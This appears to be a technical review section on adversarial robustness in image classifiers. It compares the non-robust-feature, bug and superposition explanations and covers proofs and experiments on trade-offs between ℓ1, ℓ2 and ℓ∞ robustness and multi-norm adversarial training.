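The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class as a target, and changed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network chose the target. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a person, the result looks like a normal photograph with the wrong label. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

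The model classified 63.3% of images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, where every image of one class moves to the next class in the list. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% with ordinary training.

The result with fixed targets is more informative. In that dataset every dog has the label "frog", so a network that learned what dogs look like would label dogs in the test set as frogs. The new network gave such shifted answers only 16.2% of the time and correct answers 43.7% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint changes than from the visible animals.

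When Ilyas and colleagues made the same kind of dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, they got the opposite result, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% shifted. A new network could no longer learn much from the changes. We would expect this if adversarial training had stopped the attacked network from relying on features that an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can reverse.

The account also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

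### A mismatch between two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse exactly a simple case in which inputs from two classes follow normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance. The best classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so it in effect measures a change relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The attacker measures changes with the ℓ2 norm, which treats all directions alike. The classifier is vulnerable where the data vary little, because a change there can be small in the ℓ2 norm but large relative to the spread. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree up to a scale factor.

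Robust training blends the two measures. The classifier still learns the true means, but in place of the true variance v in each direction it learns

v′ = v/2 + t + √(t·v + v²/4)

where t is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack limit. (The proof covers a slightly relaxed problem, which becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.) With t = 0 the formula gives back v. With a larger t, small variances grow by a much larger factor than big ones, so the classifier gives less weight to directions in which the data vary little.

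Suppose there are just two features. The first, x₁, has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, has means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They predict the label equally well, but x₂ is ten times easier to reverse. The ordinary classifier uses the sign of 2x₁ + 20x₂. With t = 0.1, the assumed variance of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.19 and that of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.137, and the classifier becomes 1.68x₁ + 1.46x₂. The normal distribution then gives these accuracies, in per cent:

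| Classifier | No attack | ℓ2 change up to 0.5 | Change to x₁ only, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 23.4 | 92.1 |
| ℓ2-robust | 98.5 | 93.4 | 56.9 |

The last column adds an attacker that the classifier did not train against. ℓ2 training made the classifier weaker against this attacker by shifting its reliance from x₂ to x₁. Something similar could explain why ℓ∞ training left the MNIST network easier to fool by changing a few pixels, and why Kang and colleagues found that training on strong warps lowered accuracy against other attacks. The harm comes from relying more heavily on a feature that the new attacker can reverse, not from dropping a fragile feature in itself.

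### From fragile features to narrow robustness

To explain why robustness fails to carry over from a source threat model to a target, the account needs five claims:

1. Ordinary images contain features that predict the label and that the source attack can reverse.
2. Ordinary training makes networks rely on them.
3. Training against the source attack makes a network stop relying on them.
4. Among the features it relies on afterwards are some that the target attack can reverse.
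5. These features, and not some other weakness, cause its errors under the target attack.

The experiments with mislabelled images support the first two claims for ℓ2 attacks. The failure of those experiments when the attacked network was already robust supports the third. Crawford and colleagues took a more direct measurement by searching for the smallest change that alters the features shared by several similarly trained CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training raised the average size of that change from 0.38 to 1.61 in ℓ2 and from 0.013 to 0.051 in ℓ∞.

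Ilyas and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks both to build their datasets and to measure robustness, so they did not test whether the remaining features are fragile under another threat model. Two other papers give indirect evidence. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) found that a network trained on a "robust" dataset was still vulnerable to some attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared images rebuilt with an ℓ2-robust network and images rebuilt with an ℓ∞-robust one. Under a strong ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, networks trained on the ℓ2 images had 18.9% accuracy, and networks trained on the ℓ∞ images had 14.1%. Accuracy was higher with the ℓ2 images, as expected, but the difference is small, and the two networks used to rebuild the images may have differed in other ways.

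Comparisons between norms also fit this explanation. Croce and Hein report that training against ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks gives no particular robustness to the other, while ℓ2 training gives partial robustness to both. Goh's formula would predict this pattern, since it implies that ℓ∞ attacks do the most damage to spread-out features, ℓ1 attacks to concentrated ones, and ℓ2 attacks fall in between. But Croce and Hein explain the result by how different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations are, without appealing to predictive features.

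Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training made the shared features about four times harder to change in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm, which suggests that many features that are fragile under one norm are also fragile under the other. This overlap could explain why some robustness carries over between the two norms. The measurement does not show what happens with ℓ1 attacks or warps.

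A variant of the mislabelled-image experiment, which none of these papers includes, would test the missing step. A researcher could fool an ℓ∞-trained network with warps or ℓ1 changes, label each altered image with its fixed target class, and train a new network on the result. If the new network classified normal images correctly, the ℓ∞-trained network must have relied on predictive features that the new attack can reverse. If the new network learned only the shifted labels, the attack must work in some other way.

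Even if all five claims hold, the failure could be either a coverage failure or a robustness trade-off. It is a coverage failure if enough useful features resist both attacks, because training on both will then lead a network to them. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with a single attack in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. It is a trade-off if the features that resist one attack are the ones that the other reverses, as with x₁ and x₂, because broader training then has fewer useful features to draw on. Enlarging a perturbation set can reduce the number of robustly useful features but never increase it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) shrinks the set instead, forbidding perturbations that would damage the important parts of an image so that the network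 can keep some influential features that ordinary adversarial training would remove.

### Attacks that use no predictive feature

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) directly challenges the claim that predictive features cause the errors. His attack alters images to push one CIFAR-10 network towards a wrong class and ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, towards the right one. The ℓ∞ version fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but the same images led a newly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

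Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his images. The network trained on them had 2.5% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images from a standard attack. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible objects and nothing useful from the perturbations. These attacks exploit a bug in one network, not a pattern in the data that predicts the label.

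He also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with faint pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost all test images after a change of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the weakness.

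Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that fixing bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples come from features that predict the label. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported a link between predictive features and transfer, since the attacks from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks.

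The reply defends the original claim, but the existence of fragile features is not enough to explain narrow robustness. If many attacks exploit bugs, a network might fail under a new threat model simply because training never removed the bugs that the new attack can exploit. The explanation therefore also depends on the relative share of bugs and features.

Crawford and colleagues estimate this share. For each successful attack on a network, they measure how much the altered image changes the average output of four other networks that differ only in their random start. They scale the result so that 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the attack affects little besides the chosen network. The table gives the percentage of successful ℓ∞ attacks with a value below 0.1:

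| CIFAR-10 network | Attack size | Attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3/255 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 3.5 |

Large attacks mostly change shared features, while smaller ones often exploit bugs. At 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, more than a third of the attacks that still fooled the adversarially trained network barely affected the other four networks.

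The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm. Crawford and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks to estimate these shares, so it is still unknown what mix of bugs and features causes failures under an unfamiliar attack.

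### Leakage, distillation and other kinds of learning

Another objection is that classifiers trained on the mislabelled images may be learning partly from robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh points out that an attack towards a random target may also slightly strengthen that target's robust features. Even a faint robust cue would help, because the visible object no longer predicts the label in that dataset. He trained a linear classifier using only features that provably resist small ℓ2 changes, and it reached 23.5% on the normal test set. Robust features can therefore account for part of the 63.3% in the random-target result, and 23.5% is only a lower bound because the classifier was linear. With fixed targets, the robust features point to the wrong label, and his classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The objection therefore doesn't apply to that version of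 the experiment.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, shows that a network can learn to classify normal test images from wrongly labeled ones even without the perturbations. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace sees both experiments as distillation, because the wrong labels carry information about the first network that lets the second recover part of what the first had learned.

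Ilyas and colleagues accept that their networks distil features but argue that their account predicts this. A new network could not do well on normal images by copying features that do not predict the label. The labels on Nakkiran's images also come from a trained network, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. Distillation describes how the information reaches the new network, but the first network must still have learned fragile features that predict the label.

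Goh shows a flaw in the definition by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust even though its predictive part is robust. The experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. With fixed targets, an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a new network would learn to link the robust part with the wrong class and fail on normal images. In the experiment, the new network did not fail on them.

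Li and colleagues question how useful non-robust features are outside supervised classification. They trained networks on images rebuilt with either robust or ordinary networks, using three methods that need no labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from real images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and supervised learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different supervised networks but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

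Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This weakens the idea that non-robust features are a property of the data alone, since the training method affects whether a network can use them. It is a weaker objection to using these features to explain why supervised classifiers fail, because a shortcut that works in supervised learning is enough to make them vulnerable.

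### More features than dimensions

A newer account attributes the weakness to how networks represent information internally. In this account, a "feature" is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input. A network can represent more features than the layer has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time. But if two directions v₁ and v₂ overlap, activating the first with strength a also adds a · (v₁·v₂) to the apparent strength of the second. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that these small contributions add up.

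Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed more features into the same units (greater superposition) and generally became more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. Using adversarial training to make the networks more robust reduced superposition.

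The evidence from ResNet18, a full-size image network, is less direct because nobody can count its features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But the researchers could not change superposition in ResNet18 to test whether its robustness would change too, and they say that other causes may contribute.

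In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derive the best ℓ2 attack for a small linear classifier from the overlap between its class directions. Gradient descent found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the derived ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

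Superposition and the account of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true, because their account describes which patterns in the data a network uses, while superposition concerns how the network stores them. Ilyas and colleagues hold that an attack reverses a pattern that predicts the label. With superposition, an attack can also activate features that are unrelated to either class but overlap with one that is related. Gorton and Lewis suggest that these combinations of features still involve useful parts of the network, which would explain why a new network can learn from images that look mislabelled.

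Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need for overlap. To test this, he gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he labelled non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. The normally trained network dropped no features at two of the levels.

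The experiment's design made this close match likely. The strong features have values of up to 6 and the weak ones of up to 0.2, while the attack limit is a tenth of the average input size, or about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. Since the network's task is to reconstruct its input, dropping a feature that never exceeds 0.2 barely increases its error. The network does not classify anything, so a "non-robust" feature here is a weak one, rather than a predictive one that small changes can reverse. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but it has yet to be tested in image classifiers.

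### Predicting which attacks will transfer

Both accounts make successful predictions about how attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues could predict how easily an attack would fool a network design from how much that design learned from the mislabelled images. In the small classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks on one network that also fooled another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Neither experiment measured transfer of robustness between threat models, which concerns one network facing two kinds of attack.

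For such cases, the feature account predicts that robustness will carry over to the extent that the target attack cannot reverse the features the network still uses. Goh's formula quantifies this for linear features, but doing the same for a real image network would require a list of its features and the change needed to reverse each. Without that list, the rule can explain almost any result afterwards, because one can always say that the two attacks could reverse the same features if robustness transferred, or different ones if it didn't.

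Superposition could also affect robustness differently under different norms. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others, with an inner product of 0.1 each, and an attacker can directly change the input to every feature. With a limit of ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every input by ε and raise the feature's apparent strength by ε · (1 + 50 × 0.1) = 6ε. An ℓ2 attacker can raise it by ε · √(1 + 50 × 0.01), or about 1.22ε. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the feature's own input, which raises it by ε, so the overlap doesn't help. In this simple case, reducing superposition would protect mainly against ℓ∞ attacks and do nothing against ℓ1 attacks.

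The calculation may not hold for images, because pixels are not features. Gorton and Lewis tested their small networks only with ℓ2 attacks, as did Elimadi. Stevinson and colleagues used both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks to study how attacks exploit overlap, but did not study whether training against one protects against the other. Gorton and Lewis found that some networks with the same amount of superposition differed in robustness, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. A prediction about a new threat model would have to account for that arrangement.

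## Proofs that resisting one attack can cost resistance to another

Broader training cannot produce a model that resists two attacks if one attack can reverse the features that resist the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens in a simple artificial task for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise and, in a slightly weaker form, for ℓ∞ noise and rotations. The proofs cover every classifier, so neither more data nor a larger network would help. It is much less clear whether photographs behave like the artificial task.

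### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues on the conflict between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d and α is a positive constant.

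Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95. Then η is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The strong feature is like the concentrated feature in the earlier examples, and the sum is like the spread-out one.

An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which hardly matters when it averages 200. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move every weak feature at once and so lower the sum by 400, from an average of 200 to −200. For x₀ the situation is reversed. A change of 0.04 cannot alter its sign, while a change of 2 can take it from +1 to −1. The normal distribution gives these accuracies, in per cent:

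| Classifier | No attack | ℓ1 change up to 2 | ℓ∞ change up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7 | 97.6 | 2.3 |
| Sign of x₀ | 95.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Both, with equal weight | 97.5 | 49.6 | 47.5 |

The classifier in the last row adds 200 to the sum if x₀ is positive and subtracts 200 if it is negative. This compromise does not help overall. In every row the two accuracies under attack add up to less than 100%.

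### Why the two error rates add up to at least one

Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no model has an average error rate below 1/C across the two attacks, where C is the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is one half, which a model can reach by ignoring the input and always answering +1. (With more classes, 1/C is lower than the error rate of guessing, but the theorems all concern two classes.)

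The theorem is that robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and robustness to ℓ1 changes of up to 2 are mutually exclusive in this task. The proof uses one particular attack of each kind. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, which moves its mean from yη to −yη. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀.

An input labelled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as an input labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, x₀ follows the distribution for class +1 and the weak features follow the distribution for class −1. No classifier can tell the two inputs apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

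Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and b the same probability when x₀ fits class −1 and the weak features fit class +1. Then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½ · [ a + (1 − b) ]

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½ · [ b + (1 − a) ]

The sum is 1 for any a and b. Stronger attacks may exist within the same limits, so the worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1 and the error rates to at least 1.

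The proof assumes the classifier receives only the altered input. If it also received the type of attack, it could use the sum against ℓ1 attacks and x₀ against ℓ∞ attacks, and keep 97.6% and 95.0% accuracy. The single network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* has a similar advantage because it takes the assumed attack size as a setting. Its success therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't use this method.

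The conflict also depends on how the norms measure many small changes. This table gives the size of the change needed to make each set of features look like the other class, with the same values of d and α:

| Change | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace x₀ with −x₀ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move all weak features to the other class's mean | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |

As d grows, the ℓ1 size in the bottom row grows without limit, the ℓ∞ size shrinks towards zero, and the ℓ2 size stays at 4. Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to any pair of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. Other researchers had already found a trade-off between such pairs for linear classifiers, and another between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise for data on two concentric spheres.

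### Rotations can hide the strong feature

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. They also let x₀ vary a little, with mean y and variance 1/α². The weak features all have the same distribution, so a rotation or shift matters only because it can move x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, for example, give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

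A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but then ℓ∞ noise defeats it. If it relies on x₀ instead, the attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features, which are noisy enough to make x₀ hard to find.

According to the theorem, the average error under the two attacks is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N. In the proof, moving x₀ to a random position produces inputs that look almost as if every feature were weak. The attacker can then choose a second move that makes the input look almost as if x₀ had pointed to the wrong class from the start. The match is only approximate, so the result is weaker than the one for ℓ1 noise.

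The bound is still high for realistic numbers. With N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error rate below 10% under ℓ∞ noise and another does under rotations and shifts, but any single classifier has an error rate of at least about 42.5% averaged over the two attacks.

### Attackers who combine two kinds of change

So far the attacker has had to choose one method for each input. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines two methods, using a fraction β of one method's limit and 1 − β of the other's. For example, the attacker might apply half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise to a picture.

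An attacker gains nothing by mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise against a linear classifier. The mixture changes the classifier's score by a weighted average of the changes each type of noise would cause alone at full strength, and this average cannot exceed the larger change. Mixing noise with rotation does help the attacker, even against a linear classifier, because a small shift may already move x₀ to the most damaging position, leaving the rest of the budget for noise.

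Experiments on networks trained against both attacks roughly followed these predictions. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and attacks | One method per image | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Training on two attacks can therefore still leave a coverage failure, because mixtures of the attacks lie outside both perturbation sets. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise the loss was small. Croce and Hein found further evidence that networks behave almost like linear classifiers in this respect. They trained networks on several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two perturbation sets had a radius between 0.13 and 0.44, depending on the pair, but the radius for the convex hull, which contains all the mixtures, was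 always about 0.62. The networks' ℓ2 robustness was similar for every pair, as one would expect if it depends on the convex hull.

In the artificial task, a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks and still fail against mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh reduce the ℓ∞ limit from 2η to 1.5η, raise the ℓ1 limit from 2 to 3, and take the sign of

3 · sign(x₀) + η · (x₁ + … + x_d)

With d = 10,000, the second term averages 4 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 2. When x₀ is correct, the score therefore averages 7 before an attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can also lower it by 6 by reversing x₀, but can then change the weak features only slightly. Either attack leaves the average near 1, and the classifier gets at least 65% of inputs right against an attacker who can choose either method. At the original ℓ∞ limit, the attacker could lower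 the score by 8, and the average would fall below zero.

An attacker who mixes the methods can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ limit and one third of the ℓ1 limit. That is just enough to set x₀ and the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input then carries no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2, using whichever attack gave the highest loss for each digit. The network kept 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could use any of the three norms. Of three networks each trained against a single norm, the weakest was the ℓ2 network, which kept 71.8% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks.

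It would be a mistake to treat the whole difference of 19 points as a trade-off, because some of it comes from gradient masking. This happens when a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though a successful attack exists. The effect shows up when gradient-based attacks do much worse than attacks that use only the network's answers. These are accuracies in per cent under ℓ2 attacks:

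| Trained on | Projected gradient descent | Attack without gradients | Worst of all ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| ℓ2 noise | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

The ℓ∞-trained network had almost no robustness to ℓ2 noise, although it looked more robust than the ℓ2-trained network in the gradient-based test.

The cause is a threshold much like the one that rounding creates. Some filters in the network's first layer output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3, and others switch on at 0.7. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold, but the filter's gradient is 0 at a brightness of 0, so the attacker can't use it to find which pixels to push. An attack without gradients tries changes and checks the network's outputs, so the flat region matters less.

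When the training set contained all three attacks, the network again learned thresholds against ℓ∞ noise, and these masked its gradients under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The training loss fell partly because the attack procedure stopped finding the worst images. The network was therefore not trained on the ℓ2 changes that would later fool it, which is a coverage failure even though the perturbation set included them. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that need no gradients, or on guaranteed bounds on the loss, but both require a lot of computation.

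### Separating the two failures on CIFAR-10

Gradient masking was not a visible problem in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, which limited ℓ∞ noise to 4/255 and ℓ1 noise to about 7.8. A network trained only on ℓ∞ noise was 71.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose either norm. Training on both kinds of noise raised the second figure to 61.1%. A network trained only on ℓ1 noise was 66.2% accurate under ℓ1 attacks, so without a trade-off, one model should be able to reach up to 66.2% against both, about 5 points more than the network trained on both achieved.

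Training on both attacks closed 44.7 points of the 49.8-point gap between 16.4% and 66.2%, so that much of the gap came from leaving an attack out of training. If the specialists are as good as a network can get, a trade-off could account for at most the remaining 5.1 points.

This division depends on the starting point. The ℓ1-trained network already kept 53.1% accuracy against either norm, so adding ℓ∞ noise to its training recovered only 8 points and left the same 5.1 points unrecovered.

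Croce and Hein's results allow the same calculation with larger attacks and more recent attack methods. The limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. All figures except the last two columns are accuracies in per cent when the attacker can choose any of the norms, apart from the specialist, which faces only its own:

| CIFAR-10 network | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on several norms | Weakest specialist | Points recovered | Points remaining |
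|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh's network, two norms | 16.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18, three norms | 6.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 37.7 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16, three norms | 8.1 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 43.1 | 14.4 |

In all three cases, most of the weakness came from missing coverage. The much larger remainder in the last row may partly reflect short training, since Croce and Hein adapted an existing ℓ∞-trained network with only three passes through the data. But three passes on ℓ1 noise alone raised the network's ℓ1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. The network could quickly learn to resist either norm but had more trouble resisting both at once.

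Specialists also don't always reach the highest possible robustness to their own attack. Croce and Hein briefly retrained an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 on ℓ2 noise, and it kept 69.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for one trained on ℓ2 noise from the start. If specialists can be improved this easily, the gap between them and a jointly trained network doesn't depend only on the attacks.

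### Whether the proof applies to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof depends on inputs from different classes looking the same after different attacks. Under the larger limits above, two CIFAR-10 photographs would look the same only if one with ℓ∞ noise exactly matched the other with ℓ1 noise. The original photographs could then differ by a total of at most 12 + 3,072 × 8/255, or about 108, an average of 3.5% of the brightness range for each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph. Pictures of different objects usually differ by far more.

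Two photographs that both receive ℓ∞ noise can become identical despite a larger total difference, up to 2 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 193. If photographs from different classes always differ by more than 193, a classifier that resists both attacks perfectly must exist, because every altered image could have come from only one class. People can recognise the objects after either kind of change, which also suggests that such a classifier exists. The proof therefore doesn't establish a trade-off on CIFAR-10 in the strict sense that no model could resist both attacks.

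The theorem may still describe the networks that current training produces. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the theorem's artificial features. A network that relies on such statistics would face the conflict in the theorem, even if a classifier that used the shapes of objects would not. Confirming this would require showing that the features left after training on ℓ∞ noise are the ones that ℓ1 noise reverses. The account based on predictive features lacks the same evidence.

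With rotations, some of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 is a failure of training. Rotating a photograph leaves black areas at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a model could send images with these areas to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained network. Its average accuracy under the two attacks would match these two specialists' average of 76.8%. The networks they trained on both attacks averaged only 73.0% and 72.4%, so training had failed to find a solution that exists. The argument does not settle the stricter case where the attacker chooses the more damaging attack for each image, since the specialists may fail on different images.

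### Training on several attacks at once

Croce and Hein compared five ways of training a ResNet-18 on more than one norm, with the same three limits as above. The times are for one pass through the data, which takes 151 seconds when training on ℓ∞ noise alone.

| Method | Training step | Accuracy against any of the three norms (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | Run all three attacks and average the losses | 40.1 | 479 |
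| MAX | Run all three attacks and keep the worst result for each image | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | At each step of one attack, move in whichever norm's direction raises the loss most | 43.9 | 306 |
| SAT | Pick one norm at random for each batch of images | 40.4 | 161 |
| E-AT | Use either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ noise for each batch | 42.4 | 160 |

E-AT leaves out ℓ2 noise because the convex hull of the other two sets already contains the ℓ2 ball. It lost less than two points compared with MAX and used about a third of the compute.

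Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to reduce the conflict directly. They noticed that a single pass of training on ℓ1 noise removed much of an ℓ∞-trained network's resistance to ℓ∞ noise. For images that the network classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, their method pushes its outputs under ℓ1 attacks towards its outputs under ℓ∞ attacks. It also mixes in some ordinary training. On a ResNet-18 it reached 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX. If 48.1% is the ceiling, the gap fell from 4.1 points to 3.5, a change no larger than the variation between training runs. On the WideResNet-70-16 the best result rose to 53.3%, still about 12 points below the ℓ∞ specialist.

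The gap seems to disappear with a smaller ℓ∞ limit. At 2/255, with the other limits unchanged, a ResNet-18 trained with Jiang and Singh's method kept 59.1% accuracy against any of the three norms, and 60.1% when training started from an already robust network. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 specialist, also a ResNet-18, kept 59.5% against ℓ1 noise alone. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls at these limits still each contain changes that the other does not, so neither threat model covers the other. As in the artificial task, whether one model can resist both attacks depends on how large the attacks are.

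Newer methods have brought small improvements. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method. This raised accuracy against any of the three norms from 59.1% to 59.9% at the smaller ℓ∞ limit. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, it rose from 37.1% to 37.5%. The same penalty raised the accuracy of a network trained only on ℓ∞ noise from 47.1% to as much as 48.5%, so it seems to improve adversarial training in general, and need not bring joint training any closer to the specialists. (Some figures in this literature are not comparable: *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term "union" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, which is more lenient than letting the attacker choose.)

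Another approach is to use different weights for different kinds of input. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network on ℓ1 noise and another on ℓ∞ noise, then find a path of intermediate networks between their weights. They take four "experts" from points along the path, one strongest on clean images and the others on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. The experts share most layers, and a small routing component chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, accuracy against any of the three norms was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the best earlier method they tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.7%, compared with 37.5%.

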